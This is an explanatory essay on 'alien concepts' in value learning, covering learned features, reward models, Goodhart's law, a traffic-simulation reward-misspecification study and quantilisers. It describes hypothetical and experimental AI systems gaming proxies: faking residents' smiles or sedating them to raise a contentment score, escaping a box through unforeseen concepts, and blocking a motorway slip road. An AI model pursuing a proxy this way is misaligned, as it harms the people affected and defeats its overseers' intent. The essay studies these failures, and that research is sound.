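# Alien concepts in value learning: learned features that predict human judgements but are unsafe to maximise

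## Concepts, features and learning what people value

In value learning, an AI system infers what humans value from labels, comparisons or behaviour. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) divides the task into learning human values and then acting in accordance with them. The system has to learn these values because much of what people care about is hard to define. An earlier paper by Sotala, whose abstract the research institute MIRI published, gives the examples of well-being and rights, which have no explicit formal definition even though a sophisticated autonomous system may need to base its behaviour on them.

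A system that learns from examples must represent what it learns using some set of concepts. These may be alien concepts, which fit the examples but differ from human concepts elsewhere. How likely this is, and how much harm it would do, depends on questions in both psychology and machine learning.

### Two accounts of a concept

A concept here is a way that a mind or model groups situations in order to predict, judge and act. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but two of their accounts are compatible.

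The first account starts from the brain, where different sensory areas handle a banana's look, feel and taste. Some neuroscientists hold that higher areas combine these signals into one pattern of activity, and that this pattern is the concept. Seeing a banana triggers the pattern, which then revives some of the activity that touching or tasting one would cause. To look for such shared patterns, experimenters can train a classifier on brain scans of people looking at apples and bananas, then check whether it can tell from scans of people handling the fruit which one they are holding. Abstract concepts fit this account less easily, though the pattern may include emotions and movements as well as sensations. The concept of a dog, for example, might include the routine for throwing it a ball.

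The second account is geometrical. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors (2004) builds a conceptual space out of "quality dimensions", which are the ways things seem similar or different to us, such as temperature, weight, pitch and height. Each object is a point in the space, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects are. The standard example is colour, which has the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. The concept "blue" is a region of the space they span. Hue runs in a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, whereas the wavelength of light runs along a line, so the space describes how people see colour, not the physics of light. Gärdenfors stresses this difference because an engineer building a robot usually starts from physical magnitudes, such as the delay of a radar echo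 or the pressure on a grip, and these may not be the dimensions the robot's owner uses to sort things.

Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that if two things fall under a concept, so does everything between them. The proposal connects with the finding that people judge some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin. Suppose each category has a prototype, its most typical point, and each object goes to the category with the nearest prototype. With straight-line distance, the points nearer to prototype p than to prototype q form a half-space, bounded by the plane midway between them. Each category is an overlap of such half-spaces, which is always convex.

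The convexity rule excludes some odd groupings. The best known, and one that matters for value learning, is Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Gärdenfors rejects "grue" because it does not form a convex region in the ordinary conceptual space, but one can construct a different space, with different dimensions, in which "grue" is convex and "green" is not. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, contends that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. Even if convexity is right, which concepts it allows depends mostly on the choice of dimensions, and on Gärdenfors's own account humans inherit some of their dimensions and get others through learning or from their culture.

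Until about the age of five, children do not treat the volume of a liquid as a separate dimension from its height in the glass. They think a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one, even when they have watched someone pour the same amount into both. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, apply this to values, noting that an adult and a young child may find it hard to agree on a fair division of juice. Both might want equal shares and still disagree about which division is equal.

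### Features in a trained network

An artificial neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, computes new lists from old ones in a series of layers, and produces an output. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input and uses to produce its output. It can be a single unit's activity or a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many units' activities.

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, looked for Gärdenfors's dimensions among such directions. A language model can turn the word "banana" into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and they wanted a direction that orders the embeddings of foods by sweetness. One way to find it is to average the embeddings of some sweet foods and subtract the average for some foods that are not sweet. But they point out that if banana is the only sweet example,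 the direction might capture being yellow. Their own method uses the embedding of the phrase "a very sweet food" as the direction. At first it worked poorly, because such descriptions sat in a different part of the space from the foods themselves. After further training on a small set of 123 properties with examples, the average score of one model, Llama3-8B, for ranking foods on six taste dimensions rose from 53.5 to 72.4. The space contained a direction close to the human dimension, but the description matched it closely only after training for that purpose.

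The banana problem arises when a researcher chooses a direction, and the same problem can occur when a network forms its own features. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs disagree with the data. If two features take the same value on every training example, a network that relies on one has the same loss as a network that relies on the other. The feature the network ends up with must therefore depend on something else, such as the network's architecture, its starting weights, or which feature is easier to compute.

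Philosophers described a version of this problem before there were neural networks to train. Rane and colleagues recall W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and whatever the linguist observes fits all three.

A network does group situations, though, in ways that reflect what its training rewarded. Sotala's example is DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, described in 2015. In *Space Invaders*, the agent's internal representations of two screens were close together when the screens had similar expected future scores, even if they looked different, and far apart when the expected scores differed, even if the screens looked alike. Sotala calls this a primitive concept space. It is decent evidence that a network can group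 things by value instead of appearance. But the game supplied the true score at every step, and nobody has a comparable measure of well-being.

### Learning values from labels, comparisons and behaviour

The simplest form of value learning uses labelled examples. Suppose nurses sort photographs of care-home residents into "content" and "not content", and a network learns to score each photograph by the estimated probability that a nurse would call the resident content. The labels record the nurses' verdicts but not their reasons. If most of the contented residents are smiling, the score will depend heavily on a feature that detects smiles.

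People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one, which is why much of current practice uses pairwise comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers. A reward model is trained to predict human judgements, and developers then train another system to raise the score it gives. Here the other system was an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions and training strengthens the ones that bring a higher numerical reward. While the agent trained on the predicted reward, the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which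 it is hard to write a reward by hand.

The link from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If R(a) and R(b) are the scores of two options, the model sets

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(R(winner) − R(loser)), the loss given for language models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). The loss is about 0.31 for a pair that the model orders correctly by 1 point, and about 1.31 if it gets the order wrong by 1 point.

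The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. If raters only compare answers to the same question, adding a different constant for each question changes no prediction either. A score of 7 for an answer about sleep and 5 for an answer about tax therefore does not show that people would prefer the first answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that one should judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and should not treat the raw score as an absolute utility.

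A comparison also doesn't show why the rater preferred one reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while the other is sympathetic and suggests one quick run-through. The second is warmer, about twice as long and a little more specific in its advice, so if a rater picks it, the label supports all three explanations equally. Many comparisons can separate these explanations if raters also see long cold replies and short warm ones, but not if warmth and length nearly always go together.

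Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour, rather than learning from their judgements. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. A household robot that watches someone carry full cups slowly and empty cups fast might infer that this person minds spills more than delay. But behaviour alone is not enough to identify the reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits anything a person does, because it makes every action optimal. The learner needs further assumptions, above all about how reliably people do what serves their goals.

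That last assumption can be badly wrong. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that they will receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five. A learner that assumed the pointing was a well-chosen means to an end would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Christiano and colleagues also note that demonstrations are of little use where humans cannot easily perform the task, as with a robot whose body is very unlike ours, whereas comparisons require only that people recognise good behaviour.

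### New situations, and scores as targets

Training covers only some of the situations a model could encounter. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it later encounters or brings about. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" based on the snow behind the wolves. Such a classifier does well on pictures where wolves stand in snow and other animals do not, but it mislabels a wolf on grass or a husky in a snowy garden.

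A model that does well in testing can still make many errors in use, because some kinds of case may become more common. Suppose one kind of case makes up 1 in 100 training situations, and the model gets every case of that kind wrong and everything else right. Its error rate in training is 1%. If half of the situations it meets in use are of that kind, the same model has an error rate of 50%. In general, if no kind of case becomes more than M times as common as it was in training, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of M. For a kind of case that never occurred in training, there is no such M, and the training results put no limit on the error.

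The world can shift by itself, as when fashions change or a product reaches a new country. An AI system can also cause the shift, because its actions determine which situations come next. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a system trained on a reward model's score can change the distribution of the comparisons that people make later. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their agent learned, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

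A learned score can be used to predict human judgements or as a target to maximise, and the difference matters a good deal. As a predictor, it estimates what people would think of cases that come from somewhere else. An editor might run two drafts through a reward model to guess which one readers will like. As a target, the score becomes a proxy, a quantity that a system maximises in place of what people want, and the system produces new drafts, or new states of the world, because they score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes this mismatch. Developers fit the reward function to comparisons, then use it to train an agent, which may end up with a worse policy as a result. A score that predicts accurately may still be unsafe to maximise, because a search for high scores also finds the cases that the model scores too highly.

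The network's score matches the nurses' judgements of the photographs they labelled, and perhaps of others taken in the same rooms. The network will also score a resident whose face a stroke has paralysed, one who smiles out of politeness, and any scene that a machine might arrange to raise the score. The nurses haven't judged these cases, and some of them might need to think for a while before they could. In these unlabelled cases, the score may still track contentment, or it may track smiling or something for which people have no word.

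## What makes a concept alien

### A mind that gains a dimension

Sotala (2015) used the phrase "alien concepts" in *Concept Safety*, a series of posts that opened with the question of how to give an AI concepts similar to human ones. Sotala then supposed that this had worked and that the AI later acquired new senses or ways of thinking. In Gärdenfors's terms, it would gain new quality dimensions. If its concepts go from N dimensions to N+1, something may meet all the old criteria and still differ from what people would want if they knew about the extra dimension.

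Sotala's example is Flatland, a two-dimensional world where someone has drawn a rectangle on the ground and declared the inside forbidden. Then the inhabitants discover height. The walls of the forbidden area might go up forever, or they might stop at some height, in which case entering from above might be allowed. All of these readings agree with the rectangle on the ground. If f(x, y) is the old rule and g(x, y, z) is the new one, the only requirement is that g(x, y, 0) = f(x, y), so g can take any value at every other height.

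Before aeroplanes were invented, landowners could keep others off their land, but nobody had needed to decide whether they could also keep aircraft out of the sky above it. Courts and legislators eventually limited ownership to a certain height. Sotala's example for AI is a system that is told to stay inside a box and later gains an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. It might then find a way out that does not break the rule as its new concepts represent it. The physics is fanciful, but the same problem would arise with any exit that the person who wrote the rule hadn't imagined.

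How bad this is depends on whether the old examples already varied along the new dimension. A colour-blind fruit sorter who gains colour vision can look again at the fruit that people labelled ripe and notice that most of it is red. *Communicating concepts in value learning* proposes something similar for AI, where the learner stores its examples and applies them again whenever its understanding of the world improves. This would not help in Flatland, because every example lies at height zero and the learner would find out nothing about the air by looking at them again. Sotala's own tentative solution starts from the question of what concepts are for.

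People also have to extend their concepts to new cases, and how they do so may depend on what they want. This matters for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a research proposal for getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. ELK aims partly to avoid having to teach the AI human values. Developers would train it on questions with objective answers, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and people would decide for themselves which plans to carry out. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a note by Robert Miles, disputes that this can work in very strange situations. Such situations lead people to revise their ontology, and Miles claims that their values influence the revision. If so, an AI trained on a dataset that deliberately leaves out values could learn people's present concepts accurately and still lack the information to predict how they will extend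 them.

The aeroplane case fits this claim well, since the height at which a landowner's rights should end depends on how much people want air travel and how much they want quiet. The claim is less obvious for the location of a diamond, and Miles argues for it but does not prove it. In a reply to Miles in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, called this "the good ol' Alien Concepts problem". Steiner saw the same pattern in logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if some logical truth were false. Steiner wrote that people want logical counterfactuals mainly for planning, so the definition has to take account of what they want, even though one might have expected it to come from logical inductors, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

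### Different verdicts beyond the examples

The old rule in Flatland doesn't cover the air, but a trained network usually does produce a judgement about a new situation, and people might reject it. Skade, in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, describes this risk for a critic, the part of a reinforcement learner that predicts reward. If the AI's concepts are alien, the critic may learn a "kludge of patterns" instead of clean human concepts, and then generalise unpredictably. Its predictions could be excellent throughout training, and the danger would appear when the agent searched for whatever the critic scores highly.

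More examples cannot rule this out, as Goodman's "grue" shows. If its cut-off date, t, falls after the last example in the dataset, "grue" fits the emeralds in the data as well as "green" does, however many there are. Once t has passed, people can tell that version of "grue" from "green", but a version with a later date still fits everything they have seen.

The argument also works without dates. Suppose that five yes-or-no questions describe a situation completely, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible situations, and that people have labelled 20 of them good or bad. A concept that fits all the labels can still classify each of the remaining 12 as either good or bad, so 2^12 = 4,096 concepts fit perfectly. Only one of them agrees with the human concept everywhere, and half of them are wrong about any given unlabelled situation. In general, with S situations and m labels, 2^(S−m) concepts fit. Each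 new label halves this number, but it reaches 1 only when people have labelled every situation, and thirty yes-or-no questions give more than a billion situations to label.

A learner might prefer the simplest of these concepts, but which one is simplest depends on the vocabulary it starts with, just as which one is convex depends on the choice of dimensions. In English, "grue" looks complicated because its definition joins two colours with a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if someone observes the thing before t, and green otherwise. For a person whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a date in its definition. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program helps only a little. Changing the programming language changes each length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to reorder any finite list of concepts.

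"Grue" therefore shows that agreement on the examples never guarantees agreement elsewhere. It doesn't show how often networks learn grue-like concepts, but such a concept need not involve anything as contrived as a date. If the care-home network has learned to detect smiles, its concept matches contentment in everyday pictures, which are the only ones the nurses have labelled, but not in staged pictures, where people can smile without being content.

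### Content that human language cannot express

Philosophers of language have used "alien" in a different sense. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider whether an AI's outputs could mean something that no human sentence means. Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity, traffic data and other data into a data-mining system. The system identifies a crucial factor and lists some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as its carriers. The factor might be an undetected disease, which people would only need to name. But it might also cut across "disease", "violence" and all their other categories, and then they would struggle to understand what they were looking for.

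People would at least know that the factor is a category, and they might learn it from examples or find a human category that comes close. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. Over time it might adopt an unfamiliar geometry, run spatial, temporal and political relations together, and use symbols whose meanings each depend on all the others, until nobody could recognise its output as a map. They also point out that a system can print "Lucie is high risk" without meaning that Lucie is high risk. Likewise, naming a network's output "content" doesn't settle what the output means.

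In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund does not count grue-like predicates as alien, because a language that contains them, however odd they are, has the same structure as familiar languages. He thinks some human language may even have a few simple words that would seem grue-like to the rest of us. He reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one without names and predicates, or one whose nearest equivalents to sentences have no truth conditions.

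Grue-like predicates, though they look less strange to a philosopher, are a greater worry for value learning than concepts that nobody can put into words. A grue-like predicate can match a human concept on every example and still be disastrous as a target. An inexpressible concept may do no harm. The mysterious factor in the lifespan case, for example, would be worth finding, provided people judged the system by whether they lived longer. It would become a problem if the system used such a factor in place of a human concept, for instance to decide which residents were content.

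### Three conditions

For the purposes of value learning, a concept is alien if it meets three conditions:

1. It fits the data. On the training examples its verdicts match those that people gave, apart from occasional errors.
2. It departs from the human concept outside the data. In some other situation its verdict differs from the one people would reach on reflection.
3. The departures include options that a maximiser would choose.

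Suppose a system that runs the care home can take one of three actions. Let C be the learned score for the residents' contentment, and H the score that people would give on reflection. More family visits score 0.80 on both, and better meals score 0.70 on both. Injections that fix the residents' faces in a smile score 0.97 on C and 0.05 on H. A system that maximises C orders the injections. If it cannot order them, maximising the same C leads it to arrange family visits, which is also the best choice by H. So whether a concept is alien depends partly on what the system can do, and an unchanged concept can become alien when the system that maximises it gains new abilities.

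The Alignment Newsletter's *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues* summarises one reason, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, to expect the departures that the second condition describes. People's behaviour, speech and facial expressions all carry information about their values, and in the present environment these sources suggest similar preferences. An AI's actions could change the environment a great deal, and there is no reason to expect that the sources would still do so afterwards. A learner that relied on facial expressions alone might fit today's data as well as one that relied on speech.

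A comment on *Communicating concepts in value learning* illustrates the third condition with an AI that has superhuman engineering ability and is asked to make a burrito. The AI has seen millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of unacceptable ones and objects that are not burritos. It has to build something more like the good examples than the bad ones. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would pass, because none of the examples contains such a robot. The examples are all things that people or natural processes can already make, and these are only a small part of what the AI can make.

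The burrito case meets the third condition only if the robot raises the score at least slightly, perhaps by holding the tortilla in its most typical shape. Otherwise, maximising the score would not lead the AI to include one. A search through enough designs could well find a burrito whose robot does raise the score. Someone replying to the comment asks whether a learner trained only on scans of burritos would ever form a feature for what is safe to eat, and suggests that it would be more trustworthy if its training also covered what happens to the people who eat them.

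The computer scientist Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that humans could not have thought of, and to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". He adds that nobody can give a direct example, since a human would have to think of such an option to describe it. The third condition is hard to check in advance for the same reason. Developers can compare C with H only on the options they think of, but a capable maximiser may choose a different one.

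### Finer concepts, harmless differences and experts

A concept can be finer than the human one without being alien. Suppose a network distinguishes forty kinds of contentment where the nurses have one word. If all forty fall within what the nurses call contentment, and the network scores them all alike, merging them gives back the human concept. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar relation, in which an AI's content includes a human content and adds something to it, and they think the overlap allows some communication. But a maximiser may use the part that doesn't overlap. Suppose two of the forty kinds are being at ease and being mildly sedated, which look the same in photographs, and the network scores sedation a little higher. A system that maximises the score will sedate everyone. The nurses would object as soon as they found out, so this finer concept is alien.

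Other concepts have no human counterpart and do no harm. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Been Kim pictures what humans know and what machines know as two overlapping circles. She puts move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the part that only machines know. Go players still talk about the move, and they don't quite understand how to generalise it. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo's unfamiliar way of judging positions did not have to stand in for anyone's opinion about what winning is. Kim also warns that unexpected behaviour is likely to come from what only machines know. The lack of a human counterpart is a good reason to examine a concept more closely, but it does not make the concept alien by the three conditions.

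A concept can also differ from the human one in ways that a maximiser would not exploit. If the care-home network scores black-and-white photographs slightly too low, a system that maximises the score will take colour photographs, which is harmless. But scores that are too low can also cause harm. If the network scored all sleeping residents near zero, the system could raise the score by keeping them awake.

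Experts are a harder test, because their judgements can differ from most people's in unusual cases. Some people with Parkinson's disease show little facial expression even when they feel well. A neurologist might say that such a resident is content when most people would say the opposite, though they would agree about ordinary faces. The neurologist's concept still doesn't meet the second condition, which compares a concept with the verdict people would reach on reflection, not with their first impression. People who learned about the disease would come to agree with the neurologist.

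That answer gets weaker as the expert's knowledge gets further ahead of other people's. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a present-day physicist who takes a collection of electronics back to the year 500 and would find it very hard to explain how they work. A patient listener could still, in principle, learn the physics over some years. If an AI's concept would take longer than a human lifetime to learn, it is no longer clear what people would conclude on reflection.

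People might then adopt the AI's concept without understanding it, which Cappelen and Dever call integration. Their example is the invented word "gloobish". It could mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Or people could use the AI only to fix which property the word stands for, without making the AI part of the word's meaning. The difference would matter if someone retrained the AI and its light began to flash for other things. On the first definition, "gloobish" would then apply to those things. On the second, it would still stand for the original property, and people could say that the AI had started to make mistakes.

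Deferring to an AI about a new word like "gloobish" is fairly safe, but deferring to it about an old word like "content" is risky. If people came to mean by "content" whatever the network detects, the network could never depart from their concept, because they would have given up their original one. People defer to a neurologist partly because they have other evidence that she is right, such as what her patients tell her. They would need similar evidence about the network.

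The phrase "on reflection" is the weakest part of the definition. Before the law settled how high a landowner's rights extend, landowners and pilots could have disagreed even after careful thought, so there was no single human verdict to compare a learned concept of ownership with. The definition works best where nearly everyone would agree, as they would about the injections.

### Badly written objectives, misgeneralised goals and ontological crises

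When an objective is badly written, the mistake is in the instruction. In the usual example, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns everything within reach into paper clips, though it may understand perfectly well what a paper clip is. According to Melanie Mitchell in Quanta Magazine, many alignment researchers believe that inserting goals by hand can lead to this sort of outcome, and see inverse reinforcement learning as more promising. Better wording is unlikely to be enough. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) argues that any simple sentence about human values will be insufficient, and that the same is true of most concepts. Learning from examples removes the need for such a sentence, but the learned concept may be alien.

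In goal misgeneralisation, a learner acquires a goal that leads to the same rewards as the intended goal during training but to different behaviour later. A published conversation between Alexander and Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, includes the example of a child who is punished for stealing and learns some combination of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Most people end up with at least some real aversion to stealing, but a few learn only to avoid getting caught. Either way, the child knows what stealing is and could correctly identify which of several unusual acts were thefts. A learner with an alien concept of stealing would get some of them wrong. Goal misgeneralisation and alien concepts can occur together, and they may be impossible to distinguish by behaviour alone. A system that arranges smiles might know that the residents are unhappy but have the wrong goal,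 or it might represent contentment as smiling.

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to something in its ontology, and the agent then revises the ontology so that this thing is no longer in it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes such a revision from an ordinary change of belief. Someone who learns that a dog called Fido exists gains a new belief, whereas someone who decides that there are no such things as dogs changes their ontology. The worry is that developers might make an agent that treats human beings safely, and that the agent might then stop believing in human beings. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

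Physics has a real example in the ether, the substance through which physicists once thought light travelled. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong uses the ether to illustrate "model splintering", his term for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. His work on concept extrapolation aims to carry goals across such breaks. An agent with the goal of keeping the ether still would have had nothing to act on once it learned modern physics. An alien concept, by contrast, can be present from the start of training in a system whose ontology never changes, and the system may not notice anything wrong when it applies the concept to a new case. Sotala's Flatlanders are an intermediate case. Their ontology has grown, but the rectangle still marks the same area on the ground, and they need to decide what it means only when somebody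 leaves the ground.

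## Why a good predictor can be a bad thing to maximise

The care home can illustrate, with invented numbers, how a score that predicts well can do great harm as a target.

### A smile score and a budget

Let w be the residents' well-being, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary situations. A network produces a smile score, m, which equals w plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of m is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so m explains about 99% of the variance in w.

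If the managers photograph 100 ordinary situations and pick the one with the highest m, they do almost as well as if they could measure w directly. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The situation they pick has a w of about 2.50, compared with 2.51 if they chose by w itself.

Suppose an AI system has a budget of 10 to change an average situation. It can improve well-being, which costs 1 per unit and raises m by the same amount. It can also mechanically fix the residents' faces in a smile, which costs 0.1 and lowers w by 0.5 for each unit of m gained. A system that maximises m spends the whole budget on faces, reaching m = 100 and w = −50. Spending it all on well-being would have brought both to 10.

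If the system spends x on faces and the rest on well-being, then m = 10 + 9x and w = 10 − 6x. Each unit of money moved to faces raises the score, m, by 9 and lowers the residents' well-being, w, by 6. The correlation between m and w was above 0.99 in the photographs, but across the possible ways of spending the budget, it is −1.

### What did the damage

The same network produces the score in both cases. One difference is that the system with a budget has more options. None of the 100 photographs showed a mechanically fixed face, so the managers could not have picked one.

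The budget also lets the system break the causal link between well-being and smiling. Ordinarily, residents smile because they feel well, so whatever improves their well-being also improves the score. The mechanical method moves their faces directly, so it improves the score whether or not they feel well.

Finally, the search favours errors. The score is m = w + e, where e is the error. A unit of e raises m exactly as much as a unit of w, so a maximiser increases whichever is easier to increase. The error averages only about 0.025 in the managers' pick but is 150 in the system's pick, or 1,500 times its ordinary standard deviation. Chance would practically never produce an error that large, but a search for high m finds it immediately because it is such an easy way to raise the score.

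The result depends on the prices. If fixing faces cost more than 1 per unit of m, the maximiser would spend its budget on well-being, as intended. If fixing faces were cheap but harmless, it would waste its money and leave w at 0. Greater ability could change the result in either direction, since it could lower the price of real well-being as well as the price of fixing faces. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes attempts to separate proxies that are useful to optimise from those that harm the true goal, and names causality as a central question.

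### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, which often occur together.

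The regressional form comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. This accounts for the 0.025 of error in the managers' pick. Every inexact proxy has this effect, but it is mild, because the situation with the highest m still has the highest expected value on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here, that means dividing m by 1.01.

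In the extremal form, selection leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes people have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. In other cases the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. The smile score mostly lies between −3 and 3 in ordinary life, and nobody has observed what goes with a score of 100. *Embedded Agency* warns that this form is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

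The causal form requires an intervention. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching. Mechanically fixing faces is metric manipulation that also does further harm. A similar problem can affect learned scores whenever they rely on a feature that merely accompanies quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to use length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

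The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. In the general pattern Manheim and Garrabrant describe, an agent raises the metric through a cause that was unobserved or constant when the regulator chose the metric. Fixed faces also fit this description if we treat the developers as the regulator and the AI as the agent they reward. So the same act can be causal or adversarial, depending on whose proxy we consider. In practice, it matters more to distinguish either form from the regressional one, because correcting for noise does nothing about fixed faces.

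### A traffic simulation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) demonstrated this problem in a traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents to control a car joining a motorway from a slip road, among simulated human drivers. The true aim was mainly to keep the average journey short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived. The example is old, even the larger networks were very small, and people wrote the proxy by hand.

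A hypothetical example shows how the proxy, average speed, can be higher when a car stops instead of merging. If merging slows 20 cars from 30 to 28 metres per second and the merging car also travels at 28, the average is 28. If the car stops instead, the other 20 stay at 30 and the average is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or about 28.6.

In *Aligning Massive Models*, a talk about the result, Steinhardt (2023) said that average speed was the simulator's default reward. As the networks grew, the merging at first became smoother, and then the blocking appeared quite suddenly. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had good reason to approve the proxy. Steinhardt describes optimisation as exploring a large space of possibilities to achieve a goal, and more optimisation as a wider and more diverse search. On this description, the larger networks optimised more and found an option that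 the smaller ones had missed.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies across four simulated tasks. In five cases, more capable agents achieved less of the true reward, and four of those five involved a sudden change in behaviour. The other four proxies did not fail in this way. In one Atari game, for example, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks survived longer and so also earned a better game score. In one of the five failures, a larger network lowered a simulated diabetic patient's risk but used more insulin, which was a failure only if the patient cared about the cost.

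The motorway case also doesn't quite involve a good predictor. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a given agent, and it was negative for this proxy but for no other environment they tested. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, yet the true reward could still fall. Those cases are closer to the smile score. Researchers have since measured similar declines with learned reward models.

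### Quantilisers

One response is to make the system optimise only mildly, but this takes more than setting a lower target. If the care-home system only has to reach m = 10, it can spend 1 on faces, save the other 9, and leave w at −5. Proposals for mild optimisation therefore also keep the system close to some trusted pattern of behaviour.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises work by its researcher Jessica Taylor on one such proposal, the quantiliser. Let D be a trusted distribution over actions, for example how often a careful human would take each one. The quantiliser ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a share q of D's probability, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D. With q = 1 it copies D, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to maximising the proxy over all actions with nonzero probability under D.

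No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. It follows that for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be under D. If ordinary carers would fix faces once in a million decisions, the quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000. This guarantee is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. But it is only as good as D. If D's expected harm is 0.5, the bound for q = 0.01 is 50. The same limit also applies to good actions, so a brilliant plan that careful humans would find once in a billion tries has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of being chosen.

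*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when the guarantee applies. It splits an action's true performance into U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything the proxy leaves out. It assumes that I averages at least −k under D and is never positive, so the proxy can overrate an action but never underrate it. The quantiliser's expected performance is then at least its expected U minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

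The guarantee breaks down if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit. Suppose one in ten of a nurse's routines does unnoticed good worth 10, and another one in ten does unnoticed harm worth −10. These effects cancel out, so the nurse's behaviour looks fine on average, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may keep only the harmful routines. Carey proves that when I has no limit in either direction, plain imitation of D is the only strategy that keeps a guarantee.

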